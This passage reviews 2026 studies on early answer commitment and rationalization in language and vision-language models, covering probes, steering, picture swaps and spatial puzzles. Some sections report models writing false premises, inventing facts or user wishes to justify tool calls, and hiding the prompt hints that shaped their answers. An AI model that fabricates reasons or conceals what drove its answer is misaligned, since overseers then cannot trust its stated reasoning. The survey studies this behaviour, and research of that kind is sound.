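In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They tested five small open models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone.

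Their probe is simple. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, then took the average for questions that the model went on to answer yes and subtracted the average for those it answered no:

w = average(yes) − average(no)

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction w. The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

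Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning with either dots or a wrong version. GPT-5 made the wrong version by changing a few words of the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
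|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predicted answers almost perfectly for both anachronisms and social norms, and dots changed few answers in either task. But wrong reasoning overturned most answers about anachronisms and far fewer about social norms. How well a probe predicts an answer therefore does not determine how firmly the model keeps it. Cox and colleagues describe the answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the models form them early but can still give them up.

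The models replaced correct answers with incorrect ones, so this openness was not good judgment. The wrong reasoning was also in the model's own reply, whereas contrary evidence usually comes from a user, a document or a tool, and a model may treat evidence from those sources differently from its own reasoning.

### Pushing the answer and reading the reasons

A probe shows only that activations predict the answer. To test whether they also influence it, Cox and colleagues used steering, as Yang and Jia did to shift activations towards "correct" or "incorrect". Cox's team added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote, positive to push it towards yes and negative towards no. In every model and task, steering along w changed more answers than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

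The steered models often wrote false reasons. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, one model first stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers steered it towards answering yes, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and changed its answer.

GPT-5 mini judged whether the reasoning behind such wrong answers contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion followed from what the model had written. In a random sample of 200:

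| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No false premise | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

Of the 200 cases, 155 contained a false premise and 148 had a conclusion that did not follow. When GPT-5 mini judged the same cases again, it put 81.5% of them in the same category. The 47 cases in the lower left, where the model invented a premise and argued validly from it, look most like rationalization. More than half of the cases had both faults, and this became more common with stronger steering. Many of these may therefore be damaged reasoning rather than a coherent defence of the new answer.

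The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering could have pushed it directly towards the word "yes", whatever it had settled on earlier.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before any reasoning, probes could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9, and their predictions at that point matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and whether it pushed toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

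One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. When steered towards using tools, it noted the same problem, then reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100. On one test set where this model was steered towards tools, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the changed decisions. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes. Steering models away from tools more often produced long hesitation.

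These results come close to rationalization as defined here, because changing an internal leaning caused the models to write false reasons for it. But steering continues for as long as the model writes, while an ordinary leaning may be weaker or may fade. Steering also barely changed the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write.

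*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used probes, without steering, to study models that argue for an answer hinted at in the prompt and never mention the hint. Before the reasoning began, the probes could predict this behavior about as well as GPT-5 nano could detect it from the complete text.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a model settles on an answer early depends heavily on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at each point in their reasoning. They used three methods: applying a probe to the model's activations, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and either name the answer or report that it could not yet tell.

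On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

The researchers summarized this as the gap between how fast the probe and Gemini gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one, so on hard questions Gemini gained accuracy from the written reasoning about as fast as the probe did from the activations. The two sets differed less for GPT-OSS, with a gap of 0.435 on the easy set and 0.227 on the hard one.

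When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the phrase "New World Order" once meant, its probed confidence in one option was over 90% from the start. It stayed there while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the model's probed confidence in one option rose to 90% because that option was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model took into account that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and its probed answer changed. The model revised its answer despite 90% confidence, but it did so using information that was already in the question.

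Boppana and colleagues then asked whether backtracking, such as "wait, that's wrong", reflects a real change of mind. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's probed confidence stayed above 90% throughout 215 of 522 responses. In those responses, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden insight 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. They write in the paper's summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probed belief shifts a lot, but the data don't support that, because the moments were still almost half as frequent when confidence stayed high.

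The timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to backtrack soon after a jump in probed confidence on the easy questions, but not on the hard ones. In GPT-OSS, backtracking tended to come before the jumps, and the results depended on the jump size and window length the researchers chose. Backtracking is therefore a sign that the model was less certain during that response, but it does not show that the belief changed at the sentence where the model backtracked.

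*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a model's reasoning after which its answer no longer changes. The steps before that point are informative, and those after it seem to have no causal influence on the answer. But the model generates those later steps itself, and once it has finished working out an answer, it probably won't generate anything that would change it. New information from outside might still change the answer.

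### Do stronger beliefs bend the reasoning?

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, related a model's initial belief to how it writes its reasoning and then to how it uses it. They first had three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) answer directly, and measured the strength of the belief by how concentrated the probabilities were:

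entropy = −[P(1) log P(1) + … + P(n) log P(n)] / log n

Here P(1) to P(n) are the probabilities of the n options. Entropy is 1 when all the options are equally likely and approaches 0 when one has nearly all the probability. With five options, a model that gives one of them 0.9 and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.29.

When Mistral had a strong initial belief about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter reasoning, stated its conclusion more explicitly and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. The reasoning was also more likely to support the original answer, and its relevance and completeness had less effect on the model's final answer.

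In the part of the study closest to a test of contrary evidence, one model read reasoning that a second model had written to support a different answer. The study used only reasoning that contained enough information to answer the question. The table shows how often the first model adopted the second model's answer.

| Reader and questions | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, common sense | 50% | 64% | 78% |
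| Mistral, common sense | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo 2, social situations | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral, social situations | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Wan and colleagues interpret the pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. But an unbiased reader would also change a strong belief less often than a weak one. If the other model's reasoning favours its answer by 6 to 1, then by Bayes' rule a reader with confidence 0.8 in a different answer should fall to 0.40 and switch, while a reader with confidence 0.95 should fall only to 0.76 and stay. To demonstrate bias, the researchers would have to estimate how strong the reasoning was and show that confident models revised their beliefs less than it warranted.

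The findings about the writing have a similar weakness. A model that already has the right answer would also write a short, definite explanation that supports it. The correlations fit rationalization but do not show that the belief distorted the explanation.

### The same reasoning under two prompts

Comparing two pieces of reasoning is difficult because a model words its reasoning differently each time. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid this by running the same response through the model under two different prompts. At each position in the response, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token under the two prompts. Because the response is fixed, any difference must come from the prompt.

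They applied this to stories in which the author describes a moral conflict and the model judges whether the author was in the wrong. One prompt added a user's suggestion: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The suggestion cut the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of a small DeepSeek-R1 model from 72.3% to 62.5%. Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113 of 500, based on a keyword search followed by manual checking, though the search may have missed some.

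The suggestion affected both the verdict and the wording of the reasoning. To trace how, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run to the other at chosen places. Patching both the question at the end of the prompt and "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, removed 16.2% of the difference between the two prompts for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens removed much less. In one story, a patch that undid the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" at receiving an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious". Most of the suggestion's influence lies in places the researchers did not patch.

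The same method could test commitment by replacing the user's suggestion with the model's own initial answer, holding the later reasoning fixed, and measuring whether the answer makes favourable descriptions of the evidence more probable. If "parrot" in the prompt makes a model more likely to call a hooked beak "parrot-like", that would be a measurable distortion, even if the model never used that description in an ordinary run. To attribute the effect to commitment, the experimenter would still have to show that the same answer from someone else does not produce it.

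### Evidence that arrives after the answer is settled

None of these experiments uses a probe to establish that a model has settled on an answer and then gives it new evidence against that answer. The closest behavioural design is in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), where eight models receive a document that contradicts an answer from the previous turn. That answer appears in the conversation, so a model that keeps it might just be copying the text.

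With a probe, an experimenter could remove that text. Cox and colleagues used one to predict many answers at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. If the experimenter added the contrary evidence at that point, the model would have a settled answer but no written answer to copy or written argument to rely on.

The evidence should come in known strengths. If the probed confidence is 0.9, the odds in favor of the answer are 9 to 1. Evidence of 3 to 1 against the answer should reduce confidence to 0.75, and the model should keep its answer. Evidence of 27 to 1 against it should reduce confidence to 0.25, and the model should switch. A model that keeps its answer in the first case and changes it in the second settled on the answer early but can still revise it.

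A comparison group would receive the same evidence before the question, when the model has no answer to settle on. If the evidence has less effect when it comes after the question, the model may have already settled on an answer, or it may generally be influenced more by early information, an effect that Igoe and colleagues measured in Qwen3. Repeating the comparison on questions where the probe finds no settled answer would show how much of the difference is due to order alone.

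The probe would also help explain why a final answer is wrong. If the probed belief never moved, the model may have missed the evidence or given it no weight. If the probed belief moved to the new answer but returned to the old one as the model wrote, the reasoning itself is worth examining.

### How internal measurements can mislead

A successful probe may be detecting something other than a decision. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task, rather than answers. A model might represent an iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible before it has decided what to reply. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore treats probe results only as evidence about timing unless an intervention such as steering confirms them.

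Failure to find an answer is just as ambiguous. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance on long reasoning, but probes that combined information from many tokens could read the answer from the same models. An experimenter who had tried only single-token probes would have concluded that the models had not settled on an answer.

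Another method, the logit lens, converts activations from the middle of a model directly into predictions of the next word. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the answer's probability in Qwen2.5-14B jumped from 0 to 1 between the second and third steps of a math problem. The paper suggests that the logit lens may detect when a model is ready to write the answer rather than when it has found the solution.

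How a researcher words a question about a model's activations can also affect the result. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The car has to be at the car wash, but 194 of 210 replies recommended walking. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When Jo asked which answer the model was going to give, the oracle answered "walk" for only 2 of 16 replies that recommended walking, even though the activations came from the recommendation itself. When Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, the oracle was right for 11 of the same 16.

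With the better question and activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle also output "walk" for five of the six replies that recommended driving. The model may have been leaning towards walking and switched to driving at the last moment, or the oracle may have been wrong. Six replies are too few to tell which.

Internal measurements require access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give for their leading models, and may not predict behaviour any better than the model's written reasoning does. Im and colleagues cite results from Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which adding activation-based tools to the written reasoning did not improve predictions of how a model would behave under changed conditions. Forcing a model to answer early requires no access to activations, and in the largest models that Boppana and colleagues tested, it was nearly as informative as the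 activation probe. An experiment on settled answers should therefore record both the forced answer and the probe's result, and treat an answer as settled only where they agree.

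## Do vision models register evidence against their first reading?

Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter ran a human version of the pirate example in 1964. In *Interference in Visual Recognition*, they showed adults pictures of common objects and slowly brought each picture into focus. Every picture stopped at the same level of focus, but some started much blurrier than others. People recognized a picture less often at that final focus when it had started blurrier.

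This design isolates the harm from early guessing because every viewer ends up looking at the same picture. An ideal observer would lose nothing by seeing blurrier versions first, since it could ignore them, so the loss must come from how the early views affected the viewer. Bruner and Potter attributed it partly to the difficulty of rejecting wrong guesses based on poor cues. An experimenter could repeat the test on a model by showing it increasingly sharp copies of a picture and varying how blurred the first one is. Asking for a guess at every step in one condition, and only at the end in another, would separate the effect of guessing from the effect of having blurred pictures in the context.

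In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) also used blur, but went from sharp to blurred. They took pictures from twelve question sets, blurred each one in seven steps until the outlines of objects disappeared, and counted how often three small models gave the same answer at every step. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, about half the answers stayed the same through the strongest blur, and more than 90% of those answers were correct. This shows that the models could often answer without the fine detail, but it doesn't show how a poor first guess affects later answers, because the models saw the clearest picture first.

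### Swapping the picture in the middle of an answer

Models that reason in writing often produce phrases such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they then use what is in the picture:

1. The model receives a picture and a question, and writes out its reasoning and answer. In one case, it reads an angle as 60° and calculates another angle from it.
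2. The researchers replace the picture with a very similar one that has a different correct answer. The angle is now 50°. They leave the model's reasoning unchanged.
3. They add a sentence to the end of the reasoning, in the model's own voice, announcing that it will check the figure again.
4. The model continues the same reply, with the new picture in its context.

The model processes the new picture from scratch, so the only information it still has about the old one is what it wrote. In a second condition, the researchers end the model's reply after the reasoning and add a user message asking the model to check the image again. Both conditions use the same picture and the same earlier reasoning.

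The test has 800 pairs of pictures, mostly diagrams and charts from mathematics and university-level questions. Five volunteers examined 50 pairs each and found the relevant difference every time. The table shows accuracy for four versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model family. The "Thinking" versions have extra training in long written reasoning.

| Qwen3-VL version | Either picture on its own | After the swap, same reply | After the swap, new user message |
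|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 67.5–69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 75.8–76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1–82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 84.4–88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The first column gives a range because accuracy differed slightly between the original and substitute pictures, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which set. The difference is small compared with the effect of the swap.

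All 15 models that Shi and colleagues tested did worse when they continued the same reply than when they responded to a new user message. When the researchers swapped the picture at a point where the 235B Thinking model had written a similar phrase itself, instead of inserting a sentence, its accuracy was only 35.3%, so the inserted sentence does not explain the result. The similarity between the pictures does not fully explain it either. When the new picture was unrelated to the original, the same model noticed the change in 35.6% of cases while continuing its reply and in 98.3% after a new user message.

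### Why does a new message help?

The recovery rules out several explanations. The 235B Thinking model could see the new picture and solve the problem, and the length of its earlier reasoning did not prevent this. Its old answer was still in the context after the user's message, so if having given an answer were enough to make the model keep it, the model should have kept it in both conditions. The user's request may have hinted that the answer was wrong, but a hint could not have revealed what the new picture showed.

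The difficulty therefore seems to come from continuing a reply that is already under way. Tsui's blind spot is similar, in that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. The word "Wait" removed most of that blind spot, but a whole sentence beginning with "Wait" did not have the same effect here. This is probably because Tsui's models could find the error by rereading the text, while in the swap test the reasoning may be consistent and only the picture contradicts it.

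Shi and colleagues tested which part of the user's message mattered. Inserting empty user-turn markers left the 235B Thinking model's accuracy at 37.9%. Placing an alarming notice about an "image hash mismatch" inside the model's own reply raised it to 47.8%. Only a real request in a separate turn raised it to 85.4%.

They attribute the failure to attention. The model's attention to the picture rose about twice as much after a user's request as after the inserted sentence (2.21 versus 1.07 on the paper's scale, in one layer of the 235B Thinking model). However, much of that gap arose because attention was lower before the user's request. Afterwards, the levels were 2.85 and 2.41, and in another of the four reported layers they were almost identical. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain a rise in accuracy from 34% to 85% on their own. Attention does have some effect, though, since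 doubling the weight on the picture raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8% without any user message.

Another experiment varied how much of the earlier reasoning the model could see. When it could see only the first quarter, the 235B Thinking model averaged 67.5% across the four question sets. That quarter may describe the picture without reaching an answer, so some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the model relying on its written description. This is often sensible, because pictures in a conversation do not normally change, but not once the model has written that it is checking the picture again.

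The mistakes support the same conclusion. The 235B Thinking model was wrong about both the original picture and the substitute in 80 cases, and in 72 of these it made the same mistake both times. The Instruct version did so in 48 of 92 such cases.

These results don't establish rationalization. The reasoning in the context was always the model's own, so a model that relies on any description placed in its reply would behave the same way. Inserting another model's reasoning would test this. The main condition, where the open models failed, requires writing inside the model's reply, so the researchers could test only open models in it. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, scored 88.5% normally and 86.1% after a swap with a new user message.

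### Repeating an answer that is not in the context

A model can also give the same answer to two different pictures shown in separate conversations. Commitment to an earlier reply cannot explain this, so such tests show how often to expect repeated answers without that commitment.

*Chartographer* reports these figures for charts. The researchers made ten altered versions of each chart and gave each model one chart and one question at a time. The table covers charts whose original version the model had read correctly, and averages results across nine commercial and six open models.

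| Question set | Models | Correct new answer | Different wrong answer | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

New wrong answers outnumber repeated ones in every row, so most of these errors seem to come from difficulty reading the new chart. On ChartMuseum, models did best when the answer depended on printed text and worse when they had to compare shapes or lengths.

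Some repeated answers may come from memory of the original chart. One chart showed the ages at which people take part in various activities, and the question asked which "time waster" lasts longest. After the data changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered "Watching TV" and gave a description that fitted the original chart better than the changed one. An AI judge found that explanations for repeated answers reused more claims from the original explanation (86 to 89 out of 100, compared with 58 to 66 for new wrong answers). But two explanations of the same answer will share claims anyway, so the overlap is weak evidence of memorization.

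Models repeat an answer far more often when the new picture contradicts common knowledge. Zhou and colleagues paired ordinary pictures with edited ones, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three, and asked how many legs the animal had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same count for the edited picture. The model saw the two pictures in separate conversations. If it had seen them in one, an observer might have concluded that it was defending its first count.

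The same problem affects decisions about what to measure next. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, gave six open models a picture of a physics measurement and a question about a new trial, such as whether a block will slide past a mark after a fixed push. The model could answer immediately or pay for another measurement. The distance the block slides is

d = J² / (2μgm²)

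where J is the impulse of the push, μ the friction, g gravity and m the mass. Suppose the mark is at 0.53 metres and the block has one of two possible masses. If the picture shows low friction, the block might slide 0.60 or 1.00 metres, depending on its mass. It passes the mark either way, so the model should answer. If the friction is higher, the distances might be 0.42 and 0.70 metres, and the model should measure the mass first.

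The researchers built 288 pairs of pictures in which the correct choice differed between the two pictures. When the models answered directly, they made the same choice for both pictures in 95.1% to 100% of pairs. With a sentence or two of reasoning, they did so in 70.8% to 93.8%. They changed their choices more often but did not judge much better, since the best model chose correctly for both pictures in only 5.9% of pairs.

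Saha and colleagues also checked whether the models could read the pictures. All six scored close to chance, at 49.7% to 53.5%, when asked which of two values a measurement showed. A model that cannot tell low friction from high friction has no new evidence to act on. Providing the readings as text improved the choices of four models by 9.0 to 14.2 percentage points. Even with every property supplied as a number, no model answered much more than half the questions correctly, so poor physics also contributed to the errors. The study is therefore better evidence that the models failed to register the measurements and calculated poorly than that they were attached to a choice.

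### Giving up a place that turns out to be empty

Models sometimes move away from a possibility when a picture counts against it. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 150 large aerial and satellite images. The researchers divided each image into nine regions and asked the model which one contained a small target. Then they showed it a close-up of an irrelevant region and asked again.

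Seeing nothing in a close-up is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the target would be to show up if it were there. Let p be the probability that the target is in the region, and φ the chance that a close-up would reveal it. In the researchers' model of the task, an empty close-up should change p to approximately

p(1 − φ) / [p(1 − φ) + (1 − p)]

If p is 0.20 and φ is 0.9, the probability should fall to about 0.02. If the close-up is so poor that φ is 0.3, it should fall only to about 0.15, and still rating the region as plausible is consistent with the evidence.

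When the close-ups were clear, the model's probability for the empty region it had just seen fell almost to zero, and its probability for the true location rose. The model therefore registered the negative evidence and applied it to the other regions, as belief revision requires. The reported averages don't show whether the probabilities changed by the right amount. For example, if the model had given 0.20 to the empty region and 0.40 to the true location, ruling out the empty region should raise the true location to 0.50.

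The experimenters chose which region to show, and it was not necessarily the model's first choice. The result shows that a model can rule out a location it had treated as possible, which is easier than abandoning one it has given as its answer. A small change to the design, showing a close-up of the model's first choice, would test the harder case.

Earlier tests used video. In *Black Swan* (2024), models try to explain a surprising event after seeing part of a clip, then reconsider possible explanations after seeing the rest. In a 2025 test of defeasible video entailment, a model receives a video, a conclusion and a new piece of information, and must judge whether the information strengthens or weakens the conclusion. These tests check whether a model recognizes what new evidence implies. When the test supplies the conclusion, they do not show whether the model would treat its own conclusion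 differently.

### How much does the picture count?

When a model's answer follows another source of evidence instead of the picture, the model may have extracted little from the picture or given it too little weight. Several studies from late 2026 distinguish these possibilities by measuring each source alone, then both together.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, set pictures against passages of text. In one example, the picture shows a blue sky and the passage describes a gray one. The researchers blurred the pictures, replaced words in the passages at random, and measured how strongly four small open models preferred one answer over the other. Their formula is

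log-odds of the passage's answer = b(T) × e(T) + b(V) × e(V) + prior

The prior is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The text evidence, e(T), is how far the passage alone shifts that preference. The
picture evidence, e(V), is the shift from the picture alone, and it is negative when the picture favours its own answer. The weights b(T) and b(V) are constants fitted to each model and question set. If the sources are independent, an observer following Bayes' rule would give both a weight of 1. A "biased Bayesian observer" adds up the evidence in the same way but gives one source too much or too little weight.

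For example, suppose the passage contributes +3 towards "gray", the picture contributes −1.5, and the prior is 0. A model that weights text by 0.6 and pictures by 1 gets 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so it narrowly prefers "gray". It follows the text even though it gives pictures more weight, because the passage provided stronger evidence.

Barua and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted text 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as pictures, but a clean passage supplied 1.4 to 3.1 times as much evidence as a clean picture. They fitted the weights on examples where at most one source was degraded, then predicted cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule in which the model follows its more confident source did much worse, as did a version of the formula with both weights fixed at 1.

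The name can mislead, because the weights describe what models do and the theory doesn't predict them. The researchers also measured the prior without manipulating it, so the study provides little evidence about strong expectations. In Qwen3.5, the prior had only 0.53 to 0.66 times the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, applied a similar formula to photographs paired with misleading documents. In all four open models they tested, the weights on the picture (0.59 to 0.90) and the text (0.61 to 0.78) were below 1. Each source therefore moved the answer less in combination than alone, which is a form of under-updating. For example, a weight of 0.6 makes evidence of 8 to 1 count as only about 3.5 to 1. The two LLaVA models gave the text more weight than the picture, InternVL3 gave the picture more, and Qwen2-VL weighted them almost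 equally.

Their most useful control reverses the conflict. For example, a photograph of a cat might be paired with a document that mentions a dog, and a photograph of a dog with a document that mentions a cat. A model that follows documents will answer "dog", then "cat". A model that favours "dog" will give that answer both times. LLaVA-1.6 followed the document in both cases for 40.9% of pairs, but gave the same answer both times for 40.6%. Tests of commitment need the same control, since a model may keep "parrot" only because it favours that word.

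Vankadaru and DuTell studied the conflict closest to the pirate case, in which a picture contradicts what the model expects. They strengthened or weakened the expectation by adding a phrase before the statement the model had to complete, and the answers of three LLaVA models shifted in the predicted direction. They also showed that the evidence is concentrated in the unexpected object. When they restored only that object in a heavily blurred picture, nine models chose the pictured answer 10 to 35 percentage points more often. Sharpening an object that was already clear did not help. A user can therefore expect a better photograph to help only if the first one obscured the eagle.

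The same researchers tested three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and all three also relied more on the picture when it was clearer.

Even a clear object may have little influence on the answer. In the leg-counting test, Zhou and colleagues trained probes to read the count from each layer of the model. In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the expected count, a probe at some intermediate layer had assigned the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7B version, the figure was 62.5%. Yet editing the picture multiplied the 3B model's odds of giving the new count rather than the old one by only about 1.35 on average. Zhou and colleagues then copied internal states from the run with the edited picture into the run with the ordinary one. Copying them from the middle layers barely changed the output, while copying them from the late layers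 moved it towards the new count, so the information was available before it had much influence on the answer.

Vankadaru and DuTell traced the picture's influence on the models' decisions to a small set of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network. In most of the model designs they tested, disabling 20 of these heads reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had matched the picture. Amplifying the heads reversed only 12% to 33% of the decisions that had followed the model's expectation instead. The models used the same heads when the picture agreed with their expectation, so the researchers found no separate mechanism for resisting pictures that contradicted it.

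## What do vision models do with contrary evidence during a task?

In the tests so far, the experimenter chose the evidence and when the model saw it. A model that works through a task in steps gets much of its evidence from its own actions. For example, it may turn an object and find that it had misread the scene. But if it never looks where the mistake would show, it can keep a wrong answer without having misjudged any evidence.

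### A wrong belief that lasts through a puzzle

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 125 spatial puzzles styled after CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs. A model sees a screenshot, clicks or drags, and sees the next screenshot. When ready, it presses a "Verify" button, which checks its answer once. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, and the best open model, Kimi K3, 32.0%.

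The researchers then examined failures by three open models whose full reasoning they could read: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model had tried every puzzle once, and 293 of the 375 attempts failed. Claude Opus 5.5 read each failed attempt and identified the wrong belief that led to the failure, such as a misreading of the screen. In 68% of the failures, this belief appeared within the first two steps, when the median attempt was 18% of the way through its reasoning.

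| What happened to the wrong belief | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model never questioned it | 31 | 10.6% |
| The model questioned it but did not work out the right solution | 204 | 69.6% |
| The model worked out the right solution but kept the wrong belief | 36 | 12.3% |
| The model replaced it with another wrong belief | 3 | 1.0% |
| The model ended with the correct belief | 19 | 6.5% |

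The models questioned the belief in 89.4% of the failures but gave it up in only 7.5%. They usually corrected it only when the screen showed that the puzzle was already lost. In one puzzle, a robot vacuum bounces off walls and the player has to remove toys from its path. Kimi K3 waited because it expected the robot to move right once more, but the robot turned and swallowed a ball. Kimi K3 then worked out its mistake.

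These figures do not show how often models correct a wrong belief, because the sample contains only failures. A model that corrected itself in time would usually have solved the puzzle and been excluded from the sample. If, for example, the model began with a wrong belief and corrected it in 40 of the 82 successful attempts, the share of wrong beliefs given up would be 62 out of 333, or 19%. The same problem affects the finding that models returned to the wrong belief in 36 of the 58 attempts counted as reaching the right solution, since most models that reached it and kept it would have succeeded.

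In some of the 36 cases, the model may not have been defending a first answer, because the labelling rules also count a right solution that the model wrote before it settled on its wrong belief. In one case, Qwen3.8-Max had to pick two objects that faced the same way, and it first found the right pair, a chair and a toy dog. Later it noticed that the chair's backrest looked narrower than another chair's. This was only because the chair was farther away, but the model concluded that the chair was turned and chose a toy car instead of the dog.

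### Did the models invent evidence?

Ding and colleagues also counted three behaviours that could keep a wrong belief in place. The table shows the share of attempts in which each occurred at least once.

| Behaviour | All 293 failures | 36 that found the right solution but kept the wrong belief | 31 that never questioned the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a supporting detail that the screen did not show | 74% | 86% | 55% |
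| Relying on an invented rule about how such puzzles work | 66% | 89% | 16% |
| Pressing "Verify" while unsure, to see what would happen | 55% | 81% | 32% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that models use long reasoning to defend the wrong belief instead of checking it against the screenshot. In one case that fits this description well, Qwen3.8-Max had to tap the three toys directly behind a red cylinder. It mistook a purple ball on top of the cylinder for a toy on the floor behind it. It considered that the ball might be on top and noticed that this would leave exactly three toys behind, as the puzzle required. It then wrote that it recalled toys never being stacked in such puzzles, and tapped the ball. Nothing on the screen supported that rule, but the model may simply have had a strong expectation about such puzzles, as the models that named a parrot did about pirates.

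The count of invented details is weaker evidence of rationalization than it seems, because most often the model has looked again and repeated its first misreading. In one maze puzzle, a dark wall separated a runner from a gem, but Qwen3.8-Max reported an open path, and did so again after looking at a new screenshot. If it misperceived the wall both times, it failed to register the contrary evidence and was not rationalizing.

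Such misperception is common even in the strongest models. Ding and colleagues classified the causes of 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that 57.1% came from misreading the screen. On puzzles that showed a new screenshot after every action, misreading still caused 85 of 129 failures. One model straightened a crooked photograph, examined the result, judged it level and submitted it, although it was 3° off.

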